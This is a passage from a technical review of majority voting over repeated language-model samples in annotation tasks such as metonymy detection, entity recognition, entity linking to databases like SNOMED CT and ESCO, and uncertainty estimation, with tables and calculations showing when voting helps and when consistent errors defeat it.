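| 1 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| 7 | 54.5 | 48.0 | 67.4 |
| 9 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 68.3 |

With reasoning, the larger model gained five points, and its score was still rising at nine runs. Precision rose from 57.5 to 61.9 and recall from 70.6 to 76.3. Accuracy over all sentences rose less, from 78.1% to 79.4%, because the score for literal uses hardly changed. The baseline is a single sampled run, so part of the gain may only offset the noise from sampling. A small BERT model trained on labelled sentences still did better, with an F1 of 75.2.

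Ghosh and Jiang explain the gain by saying that the model can reason differently on each run, so the vote removes the occasional bad answer. For example, the 70B model wrongly labelled "artist" as metonymic in a sentence about a West African artist criticising police brutality. GPT-4o labelled it correctly, and the researchers regard such mistakes as random errors that voting can reduce. Both models missed the metonymy in a sentence where someone "heard" a flute, in which "flute" stands for the music. Voting is less likely to help if a model misreads that kind of sentence every time.

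The small model's gain of 0.8 points is very weak evidence of improvement, because the paper reports the model's one-run score as 47.3 in one place and 46.5 in another, a difference as large as the gain.

Voting also loses its usual advantage in a task with two labels, because the wrong votes all go to the same label. A vote over nine samples raises accuracy from 60% to 73% on sentences where the model is right in 60% of its samples, but lowers it from 40% to 27% where the model is right in only 40%. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, the model gets half of them right with or without voting. The small model's answers may therefore have varied a lot even though voting changed its results little.

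### Why repeated labels are often identical

Voting improved the direct prompt's results very little, perhaps because the model gave nearly the same answers each time. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that would explain this. The researchers studied texts that can have several labels, such as the emotions in a tweet. A model writes these labels one after another, and the researchers recorded the probability of every permitted label at each step.

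At most steps, Llama 3 models put nearly all the probability on one label. This concentration was stronger in larger models and in those with further training. On tweets with eleven possible emotions, the base 8B model most often gave its top label a probability of about 40%, while the instruction-tuned 70B model often gave it close to 100%. One label dominated even when the model went on to write a second, which often had a probability near zero at the first step. On the same tweets, the second most likely label at the first step was not the next label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

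If a model gives one label a probability of 98% and the only other label 2%, five samples at a temperature of 1 will all give the more likely label 90% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, that label's probability rises to 99.6%, and all five samples give it 98% of the time. If the label is wrong, the vote will almost always return it with full agreement. Even a temperature of 2 only lowers its probability to 87.5%, so a vote would still rarely choose the other label.

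Vote shares are also a poor guide to how strongly a label applies. Half of the human readers may see sadness in a tweet, while the model includes sadness in nearly all its samples or in nearly none. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 then gives the same output. The examples in the prompt matter more than the threshold. Ma and colleagues found that the share of outputs with several labels roughly followed the share of multi-label examples in the prompt. If a prompt contains only single-label examples, most samples may leave out the second label, and voting cannot restore it.

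The metonymy results suggest that reasoning before giving the label can increase variation. Asking about each label separately is another way to avoid competition between labels. For the instruction-tuned 70B model, this raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.43 on a collection of emotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral themes. These scores come from single answers, and the main experiments did not test voting.

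### Votes among eleven models

Different models may disagree where repeated samples from one model do not. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) collected one label per text from each of eleven models by six developers, all available in December 2025. They used 1,000 texts from each of four standard collections and tried two prompts on the last. The scores are macro-F1, here the average F1 over the labels:

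| Task | Middle-ranked model | Vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Types of encyclopedia entry | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Purpose of a citation, detailed prompt | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Purpose of a citation, short prompt | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.767 |

The vote always scored higher than the middle-ranked model but never higher than the best one. (The paper's list of highlights gives 0.987 as the vote's score, but that is GPT-5.1's score.) Voting is still useful to someone who does not know which model to choose, because a model's rank can change from task to task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best on news topics and citations but ninth of the eleven on encyclopedia entries. With a few hundred labelled texts, however, a user could often find a single model that beats the vote, and pay for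 one answer instead of eleven.

Agreement with the majority is a poor way to find the best model. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, although only GPT-5 nano agreed with the vote less often. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most often, on 97.4% of the texts, but scored only 0.861. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest that agreement with the vote could help users drop or weight models, but on this task that would have penalised the best model.

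These results come from models built by different developers, which have different training and may make different mistakes, so the effect of repeatedly sampling one model (self-consistency) would have to be tested separately.

### Voting on a name and then on its type

In entity recognition, a sample can find the right name but give it the wrong type, or mark too many words. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, therefore voted in two stages. They first kept each span of text that more than half of the samples had marked as an entity, then assigned each of those spans the type that most samples had given it.

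Suppose a model labels the entities in "Jordan beat Oman in Amman" five times. Two samples mark "Jordan" as an organisation, one as a place and one as a person, and the fifth leaves it out. A program that requires a majority for the span and type together would drop "Jordan", because no combination has more than two votes. A program that votes on the span first and then on the type would keep "Jordan", with four votes out of five, and label it an organisation. This retains an entity that most samples found, but only two samples support its type. A program that reports one agreement score should therefore use the lower of the span and type scores.

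The researchers tested GPT-3.5 with five samples at a temperature of 0.7, against one answer at temperature zero. Their basic method asked for one type at a time in a continuing dialogue, such as all the people and then all the places. They voted either after each question, putting the winning answer into the dialogue before the next question, or at the end of five separate dialogues. The scores are F1:

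| Test set | One answer | Vote after each question | Vote over whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant reports | 36.57 | 33.46 | 26.98 |
| Power-plant reports with names inside names | 30.14 | 32.15 | 31.92 |
| OntoNotes 4 (Chinese) | 38.79 | 39.57 | 39.15 |
| ACE05 (English) | 35.57 | 31.98 | 34.38 |

Voting over whole dialogues lowered the score by 9.59 points on the first set and raised it by 1.78 on the second, although both contain reports from nuclear power plants. The gains on OntoNotes are smaller than the variation in results between the three random sets of 300 sentences that the researchers averaged over. When the model had to find entities of all types in one answer, voting changed F1 by at most one point on each of the four sets.

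Xie and colleagues do not explain the large loss. Errors at the higher temperature may have spread through each dialogue. Early answers affect later ones, so the five dialogues may have diverged until few spans had a majority. Voting after each question would limit the divergence, and it did lose less. The order of the questions also mattered a great deal on this set. An order chosen by experts scored 36.57, while one suggested by ChatGPT scored 30.52. But order mattered even more on the set with names inside names, where voting helped, so divergence is at best part of the explanation. The comparison also changes the temperature and the number of samples together. A single answer at 0.7 would have shown how much of the loss came from sampling.

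The paper offers an explanation for the gains with prompts that include grammatical information. This information can help the model but is hard to use, so it causes more mistakes, some of which the vote filters out. The largest gain fits this explanation. On ACE05, when GPT-3.5 first had to work out each sentence's phrase structure itself, a single answer had an F1 of only 22.23, and voting raised this to 33.95. But a single answer without that instruction scored 35.57, so voting recovered only most of the loss the instruction had caused. On the first power-plant set, the best score with voting was 41.97, against 39.77 for the best prompt without it. The researchers write that voting can always help when a prompt includes grammatical information, but their results include exceptions. On ACE05, for example, voting lowered F1 from 34.34 to 30.69 when the prompt included a parser's analysis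 of which words depend on which.

### Historical texts and automatic annotation

Two later studies used three predictions from DeepSeek-V3. In *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, Zhang and Colavizza (2025) worked with thirteen sets of newspapers and commentaries from the eighteenth to the twentieth century. They ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, because the answers sometimes varied even at that setting. A program took the majority label for each token and left the token unmarked if all three runs gave different results.

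The best voted result for each set was compared with the average of the three runs using the best prompt for that set. With voting, average F1 rose from 0.579 to 0.581 under strict scoring, which requires the exact words and type, and from 0.696 to 0.700 under lenient scoring, which accepts any overlap with the right type. Only the lenient gain was statistically significant. The strict results ranged from a gain of 0.009 on Finnish newspapers to a loss of 0.010 on one German set.

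A token vote can produce this pattern by keeping only part of a name. For example, if the text mentions the "Cambridge Journal of Philology" and the three runs mark the whole title, "Journal of Philology" and "Journal", the vote returns "Journal of Philology". This counts as correct under lenient scoring but not under strict scoring. A vote on whole spans would return nothing, because no two runs marked the same span.

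Adding one randomly chosen worked example to the prompt helped far more than voting. It raised average strict F1 from 0.434 to 0.554 without extra requests. Voting across three runs could hardly have helped much, because the answers varied so little at temperature zero.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, added more variation. They gave DeepSeek-V3 100 labelled sentences as examples and had it mark the names in 2,000 new sentences for each of five subjects, such as music and politics. To save requests, they repeated only the half of the sentences with the lowest confidence. The confidence *C* of an output was

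$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_k$$

where *N* is the total number of tokens in the marked entities and their tags, and *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gave to the *k*-th of these tokens. This is the average log-probability of everything the model marked. It says nothing about names that the model left out, so a sentence with a missing name can look safe and escape the vote. If the model marks nothing at all, the formula divides by zero.

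For each doubtful sentence, the researchers drew two more predictions, with varied sampling and the examples in a different order. They kept a span if at least two of the three predictions contained it, and assigned it the majority type. A BERT model trained on the resulting labels reached an average F1 of 83.70, compared with 83.01 when each sentence had one prediction. All five subjects improved, by 0.43 to 1.08 points. The gain is small but fairly consistent, given that scores varied by about 0.3 points between training runs.

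These are the BERT model's scores, so they measure label quality only indirectly. BERT trained on the single predictions also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 did when it labelled the test sentences itself (79.44). Training on many sentences may average out some random labelling errors, which would leave fewer for a vote to correct. Zhang and colleagues did not test the vote on DeepSeek-V3's own answers to the test sentences.

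Using extra requests to correct the model's answer worked better than voting and raised the average to 84.80. The researchers asked the model to remove wrongly marked text, then add missing names, and finally correct the types, with examples of each error in the prompts. One likely reason for the improvement is that the second request can recover a name the model missed at first, while voting can only keep names that already appear in enough samples.

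### Missing and invented names

Voting affects recall differently depending on the type of output. With two labels, a vote can correct a missed case as easily as a false positive, and recall rose in the metonymy study. In entity recognition, as with other lists, a majority vote drops any name, correct or not, that the model finds in only two of five samples.

Disagreement about boundaries can remove a name even when every sample finds it. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model marked "German athlete Bao Lizzo" as a person, although only "Bao Lizzo" was correct. If two of five samples marked the name alone, two included "athlete" and one marked all four words, no version would have a majority, and exact matching would drop the name. Voting first on groups of overlapping spans, and then on their boundaries, would avoid this.

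The best evidence on missing and invented names comes from error counts that Xie and colleagues published for two test sets. They compared asking for all entity types at once, asking for one type at a time, and a combined method that added grammatical information, instructions to use it, and voting.

| Error | OntoNotes 4: all at once | One type at a time | Combined | Power plant: all at once | One type at a time | Combined |
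|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name absent from the text | 3 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| Marked text that overlaps no correct entity | 334 | 220 | 176 | 439 | 406 | 279 |
| Wrong type | 141 | 150 | 156 | 90 | 66 | 65 |
| Missed entity | 23 | 41 | 43 | 65 | 37 | 56 |

The combined method produced far fewer invented names than asking about one entity type at a time. But asking separate questions had caused most of those inventions, perhaps because a question about people encourages the model to name someone even if the text mentions nobody. On OntoNotes, the combined method still produced more than three times as many invented names as the simplest prompt. Compared with separate questions, it also missed 19 more entities in the power-plant reports and about the same number on OntoNotes.

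These counts cannot show what voting did, because the grammatical information changed at the same time. None of the five studies measured the effect of voting alone on fabricated output. Zhang and Colavizza discarded every name that a program could not find in the text, so their vote had no invented names of this kind left to remove. They counted text wrongly marked as an entity, but only to compare prompts. Their prompt told the model that every passage contained entities and that it must never return an empty list. In a passage without entities, all three runs would have had to mark something, and a vote might well have kept it.

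A search like theirs is enough to find names absent from the text, but it cannot detect words in the text that the model wrongly marks as entities. These errors are far more common in the counts above. To measure whether voting removes them, a study would need to keep the prompt fixed and count them in one answer at temperature zero, one sample at the voting temperature, and the voted answer.

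## Results in linking text to database entries

Entity linking connects a phrase in a text, called a mention, to the right entry in a database. For example, a model that has marked "Paris" as a place must still determine whether the writer meant the capital of France or Paris, Texas. Models either write the entry's identifier from memory or pick from a list of candidates that a search program has retrieved. A model that writes from memory may invent an identifier. One that picks from a list rarely does, but it fails whenever the search has missed the right entry.

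### Identifiers written from memory

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* tested both designs on 68 hospital discharge summaries. The models had to find the mentions themselves and link each one to a SNOMED CT code. In the retrieval design, a program compared embeddings to find the five official names closest to each mention, and the model chose among them. The table gives the share of codes that did not exist in the current US edition:

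| Model | From memory, all codes | From memory, each distinct code counted once | With retrieval, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 0.003% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 0.003% |

The middle column is higher because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones. With two other prompts that did not use retrieval, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes did not exist. With retrieval, each Claude model invented only one code. These errors may have occurred only because the models had to copy out the chosen code instead of giving its position in the list.

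Retrieval's effect on the quality of the links is less clear. For Claude Opus 4.6, F1 fell from 61.2% to 22.6%, but a score for the overlap between the text linked to each code and the correct text rose from 9.0% to 14.6%. F1 also fell and the overlap score also rose for the other two models. The search supplied only five candidates, and a model cannot choose a code that the search left out.

A simple lookup would remove the nonexistent codes too, but it would leave the real codes that were wrong, and there were many of these. When the researchers supplied the correct mentions and asked only for the codes, the results were:

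| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

After a lookup, only 52% of the remaining codes from Claude Opus would be correct. The middle column probably overstates the problem, because many of the reference answers came from the researchers' own commercial coding system. A code slightly broader or narrower than the one that system assigned counts as wrong, even if a doctor would accept it.

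The lookup also has to use a list of active SNOMED CT codes. Without retrieval, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes were real but retired, and a check of the last digit alone would accept them. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests. One of these was the correct LOINC code for the abbreviation MCV, but it would be useless in a SNOMED CT field.

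The study did not test voting, so it does not show whether the wrong codes would have varied across samples. While preparing the prompts, the researchers found that longer reasoning added "unnecessary variance" and lowered accuracy, so they asked for short, direct answers. Voting can help only if the answers vary, so longer reasoning might work better with voting.

### Voting on a list of candidates

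Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *LELA*, did test voting, with a system that picks from a list. One of their examples comes from a fan-written encyclopedia of a fantasy world, where a tribe worships several gods, "especially Maztica and Tezca". Maztica is the name of a goddess but also of a continent, and each has its own entry. The system works in four steps:

1. Retrieve: a search program fetches 64 candidate entries for the mention, or 200 in one of the tests.
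2. Rerank: a small language model reads the text with one candidate at a time and judges whether they match. The system keeps the ten candidates with the highest scores.
3. Select: a larger model reads the text, with the mention in square brackets, and a numbered list of the ten names and descriptions. It reasons about them and returns a number.
4. Vote: the system repeats the third step ten times and returns the most frequent choice.

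In the second step, a candidate's score is the probability that the small model gives to the token "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options.

Every sample returns a number from the same list, so matching answers is trivial as long as the list stays in the same order. If a program shuffles the candidates between samples, it has to convert each number back into its entry before counting votes.

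The main test of voting used ZESHEL, a collection of 10,000 mentions from fan-written sites about Forgotten Realms (the fantasy world above), Lego, Star Trek and the card game Yu-Gi-Oh. The scores are accuracies, averaged over the four subjects:

| Model | One sample | Vote over ten samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 76.48 | 83.11 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.03 | 76.79 | 5.76 |
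| Qwen3-4B | 63.51 | 68.00 | 4.49 |

Voting improved every model's score on every subject, by 2.6 to 7.3 points. The gains were much more consistent than in the studies of entity recognition, although the baseline is again a random sample rather than an answer at temperature zero.

Other parts of the system mattered more. Removing written reasoning lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 23 and 28 points, and removing the candidate descriptions lowered all three models' scores by about 10 to 12. Reranking made no difference to Magistral but added 4.4 and 5.9 points for the Qwen models, which performed less well with all 64 candidates. In the Maztica example, the system chose the continent from the full list and the goddess from the list of ten.

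These accuracies cover only the 68% of mentions whose correct entry was among the 64 candidates. The best model therefore linked only about 56% of all mentions correctly. Drawing more samples cannot help with the 32% whose correct entry was missing, because the model can choose only from the candidates.

### How much of the gain came from replacing invalid answers

Some samples contain no usable answer, for example because the reasoning never arrives at a number from the list. If only one sample is drawn, this is an error, but a vote uses the other samples instead. Haffoudhi and colleagues varied the number of samples and found that accuracy levelled off at about three. Adding the second sample improved accuracy the most and also sharply reduced the share of invalid outputs.

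That timing suggests that replacement was important, because two usable answers cannot outvote anything. If they agree, the result is the same as with one sample. If they disagree, the vote is a tie, and choosing between them at random is right as often as a single sample is. (A tie-break that prefers the candidate higher on the list might do slightly better.)

A simple calculation gives the failure rate that would explain the whole gain. Suppose each sample is invalid with probability *v*, independently of the others, and usable answers are correct with probability *q*. If the only benefit of extra samples is to replace invalid ones, the accuracy with *n* samples is

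$$(1-v^n)\,q$$

For Magistral, a failure rate of 8.0% fits the scores for one and ten samples. The formula then gives:

| Samples | Accuracy if voting only replaces invalid answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.48 |
| 2 | 82.58 |
| 3 | 83.07 |
| 10 | 83.11 |

This has the same pattern as the experiment, with a large change at two samples and almost none after three. The corresponding failure rates for the Qwen models are 7.5% and 6.6%. These are the rates that would be needed, not measurements, because the paper shows the actual rates only in a chart. If Magistral's true rate were 4%, replacement would account for about half of its gain. It would account for less if the failures were concentrated on a few difficult mentions, because the second sample would then often fail too.

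Haffoudhi and colleagues argue that replacement was not the only benefit, because the samples often disagreed. All ten chose the same candidate in about 60% of cases, while they were split between two candidates in about 25% and three in fewer than 10%. One answer could therefore outvote another in about 40% of cases. But accuracy levelled off after three samples, and it should have kept rising if outvoting had produced most of the gain. For example, if a model chooses between two candidates and is right 60% of the time, voting across nine samples raises accuracy by about 13 points, but voting across three raises it by only about 5. Voting would help with some mentions and hurt with others, and the early plateau suggests that these effects nearly cancelled out. Replacement therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the exact share cannot be determined from the published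 figures.

The researchers did not compare voting with a system that draws one sample and tries again only if the answer is invalid. At a failure rate of 8%, this would take about 1.1 requests per mention instead of ten. It would save considerable time, since Magistral with ten samples needed 44 seconds per mention on ZESHEL. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reduced this to 27 seconds by drawing three samples and limiting the context length, but this lowered accuracy somewhat.

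### Mentions that have no entry

On ZESHEL, every scored mention had a correct entry on the list of candidates. Real databases have gaps, and a system should return no link when the correct entry is missing. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this with ESCO, a European catalogue of occupational skills. Of 1,824 phrases from job advertisements, 813 had no counterpart in the catalogue. One was "develop tools", in a sentence about helping a company's internal teams. The candidates included business process modelling and software frameworks, but the right choice was "None of the candidates", which the system offered as option 0.

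With ten-sample voting in place, the system seldom chose it:

| Model and search method | Mentions without an entry, correctly left unlinked | Mentions with an entry, correctly linked |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small, embeddings | 5.4% | 43.9% |
| Magistral Small, keywords | 7.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, embeddings | 28.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, keywords | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, embeddings | 8.4% | 41.3% |
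| Qwen3-4B, keywords | 14.9% | 41.2% |

The configuration in the first row, which uses the system's default model, correctly left only 44 of the 813 mentions unlinked. It linked the other 769 to real skills that the phrases did not mean. It also made 444 correct links, so at most 37% of its links were right. A program that always answered "None" would have been right on 44.6% of all phrases, more than any version in the table.

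The model could decline to answer, but it may tend to choose a related skill over no answer, and voting cannot correct that tendency if it recurs in most samples. In the ReWiSe experiment, "None" had an advantage because the votes for cities were split. Here it evidently received too few votes for that to matter. The researchers compared one sample with ten only on ZESHEL, so it is not known whether voting reduced or worsened the problem on ESCO. An agreement threshold would have blocked the false links only where the samples disagreed about them, and the paper does not report agreement for this test.

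The choice of model and search method had a large effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B was clearly worse than Magistral on ZESHEL, but with keyword search it recognised more than five times as many missing entries. Anyone who chose a model from the ZESHEL results alone would have picked the one that made the most false links on ESCO. Keyword search found the correct skill less often than embedding search (80.8% against 95.6%), but it may also have retrieved fewer plausible near-matches, which would make "None" easier to choose. Moving "None" to the end of the list or to a random position changed the recognition rate by at most about three percentage points.

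### The order of the candidates

A model's choice can depend on where an entry appears in the list. Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025), in *AGNUS LLM*, shuffled the candidates ten times for a standard collection of news articles and measured F1 after each shuffle. They chose the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability, so sampling noise played no part:

| Model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | F1 with order removed |
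|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral | 32.5 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.6 | 72.8 | 64.5 |

Position bias is a problem for voting because samples from the same prompt all use the same candidate order. A candidate favored by its position is favored in every sample, and the resulting agreement looks like evidence that the entry is correct. Shuffling the list separately for each sample would make some of these errors differ between samples, so that voting could reduce them.

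Noullet and colleagues instead removed the effect of candidate order inside the model. They gave all the candidates the same range of position numbers and prevented the model from using one candidate's text while processing another's. The result was then the same for every order, and close to the average over the shuffles. Like the comparison of learned summaries, this method requires access to the model's internals.

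When Llama 3's output was not restricted to names on the candidate list, its average F1 over four ways of describing the candidates fell by 5.2 points, even though a program matched each answer to the most similar candidate. When unrestricted answers had to match a candidate's name exactly, the scores were close to zero. LELA asks for a number instead of a name, which avoids most of this problem without changing the model.

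Order mattered less in LELA, at least for the larger models. The researchers compared the reranker's order with a random one on ZESHEL, this time averaging accuracy over all mentions together. Random order lowered Magistral's accuracy only from 81.88% to 81.56% and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 74.42% to 72.92%, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's from 65.84% to 61.00%. Moving the correct answer to the top gave Qwen3-4B 65.20%, slightly less than the reranker's order, so a simple preference for the first position does not explain its results.

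The reranker's order is a useful hint for a small model, and shuffling the candidates discards it. One compromise is to use the reranker's order for the answer, then draw a few extra samples with the candidates shuffled to check whether the model still makes the same choice. If the choice changes, the program can pass the mention to a person.

### Estimating uncertainty from one answer

Ten samples per mention soon become expensive when the mentions are the cells of a large table. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, looked for a cheaper way to find doubtful links. They first ran five models ten times each on 2,000 table cells, with lists of candidates from Wikidata, a public database of facts. These are the shares of cells for which a model gave the same answer all ten times:

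| Model | Same correct answer | Same wrong answer | Wrong share of unanimous answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 6% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| TableLlama | 79% | 3% | 4% |

No agreement threshold can catch the unanimous errors in the second column. About one in eight of Gemma 2 9B's unanimous answers was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest unanimous errors because it gave few unanimous answers of any kind, not because it was especially accurate.

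Bono and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to predict, from only one answer, how much the ten answers to a prompt would vary. Its inputs were the highest next-token probability and the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each of the first ten generated tokens. Training required repeated runs on some of the cells but no correct answers, and the predictions became stable after 10% to 20% of the data. For a table with 100,000 cells, 400 training cells would require 4,000 runs and every other cell would need one, for a total of about 104,000 runs. Sampling ten answers for every cell would take a million.

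Predicted disagreement was nearly as good as real disagreement at finding unreliable answers from TableLlama and Gemma 2 9B, but clearly worse for the other three models. For all five, it was better than perplexity, a simpler measure based on the average log-probability of the answer. The researchers also simulated a person correcting the most doubtful links first. Choosing the links by predicted disagreement gave most of the improvement that choosing them by disagreement among ten real samples did.

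Sampling fewer times also saves money, but measuring uncertainty may take more samples than choosing an answer. For TableLlama, disagreement among three samples, based on their first ten tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the full ten-sample measure, and this rose to 0.89 with five samples. LELA's accuracy leveled off by three samples, but that few would rank the links to check rather coarsely.

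The single-answer method flags links for review but does not change them, so it cannot replace voting where voting improves accuracy. It can also miss the same errors as the samples it learned from, because a wrong answer that appears in all ten runs has a disagreement of zero, and the statistical model is therefore trained to treat it as safe.

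## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

A wrong answer can appear in every sample, as happened in the table-linking experiment by Bono and colleagues. No voting threshold filters out such an answer, and drawing more samples doesn't help either, because a larger sample only makes it clearer which answer the model is most likely to give.

### What the vote converges on

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to each of two questions in 40% of its samples. On question A, three wrong answers appear in 20% of the samples each. On question B, one wrong answer appears in 50% and another in 10%.

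*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the exact chance that the vote is right. If there are *M* possible answers, and answer *j* has probability *p*ⱼ and gets *c*ⱼ of the *N* votes, the correct answer (number 1) wins outright with probability

$$\sum_{c_1>\max(c_2,\dots,c_M)} N!\,\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{p_j^{\,c_j}}{c_j!}$$

The sum runs over every division of the votes that leaves the correct answer in front. With ties broken at random, the chances for the two questions are:

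| Samples | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 63% | 36% |
| 101 | about 99% | about 14% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common answer. As samples are added, the vote's accuracy over a whole dataset approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Accuracy can rise above that share before falling toward it. If half the questions are like A and half are like B, average accuracy rises from 40% with one sample to about 57% with 101, then falls toward 50%, because the vote settles faster on A than on B.

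The speed depends on the leading answer's margin. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if there are *M* possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by γ, a vote over *K* samples returns it with probability at least

$$1-(M-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

This bound guarantees a 95% chance of the correct answer with 205 samples on question A, where the correct answer leads by 0.2, and a 95% chance of the wrong answer with 738 samples on question B, where the wrong answer leads by 0.1. The bound is cautious, since 101 samples are already more than enough for A, but it shows that halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. A test with five or ten samples may therefore miss most of the harm a larger vote does when a wrong answer leads narrowly.

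### Independent samples and persistent errors

Samples from one prompt are statistically independent, because the random draws behind one do not affect the next. They can still repeat the same error, just as ten independent throws of a loaded die may give mostly sixes.

A model can also fail repeatedly on the same inputs. Suppose a model sorts texts into two classes and is right 70% of the time. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every text, a majority vote over eleven samples is right 92% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of the texts and always wrong on the others, the vote stays at 70%. Single-sample accuracy is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict how much voting will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) found this in practice on two binary classification tasks. In one comparison, the model with the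 lower single-sample accuracy was the more accurate one after voting.

*MortarBench* (2026) measured how persistent models' errors were on questions about mortgage applications. The researchers generated two sets of documents for each question and calculated how much more likely a model was to err on the second set if it had erred on the first than if it had answered correctly. A ratio of 1 would mean that the errors were unrelated. The ratio was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Gemini.

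The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the models and not from random variation. The ratio does not support so strong a conclusion, because differences in difficulty between questions could produce it on their own. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, the ratio is 4.6, even if the samples are independent and the mistakes are different each time. The ratio does show that errors cluster on particular questions, so a calculation that assumes the same chance of error for every input will overstate the benefit of voting.

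### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's greedy answer to a question with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, according to two-way entailment, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with between one and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, voting therefore cannot fix a growing share of the errors that remain. The same pattern appeared on the law-school admission test, where the few errors the strongest models made were identical in all five samples.

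Tan and colleagues then tested whether error detectors could tell wrong answers from correct ones. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
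| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.925 | 0.792 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples agree, their entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not use agreement and still did worse. Self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its activations.

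The study covered short answers from models released in 2024. It sampled them at a temperature of 0.5, which is rather low, so some of the errors might have varied at a higher setting. But the entailment rule often separates answers that differ only in detail, which would make the count of self-consistent errors too low. Tan and colleagues do not determine what causes these errors.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) used questions that followed templates such as "What is X's occupation?" Chauhan suggests that, for a little-known person, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes settled on the most common answer for the template, such as "politician", and repeated it confidently across samples. This explanation is based on a pattern in the scores and was not tested separately, but it is plausible. The same error could easily occur in a database field for occupation, nationality or language, because these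 fields have obvious defaults that a model with no information about the person may return every time.

Chauhan also asked three models 500 questions that have no answer. Between 88% and 93% of the responses were confidently invented answers, and none of the scores based on agreement, token probability or another model's judgement reliably identified them. It is less clear whether the invented answers agreed with one another, because the analysis for GPT-4o and Gemini counted answers as agreeing only if their wording was identical, which gave a score of zero on every question.

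### How often high agreement is wrong

The largest audit of agreement comes from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In a graduate computer-science course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question they tried, at a temperature of 1. This produced 5,300 sets of samples, or 265,000 answers, from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. These are the results for GPQA:

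| Model | Votes wrong overall | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Votes wrong in those sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

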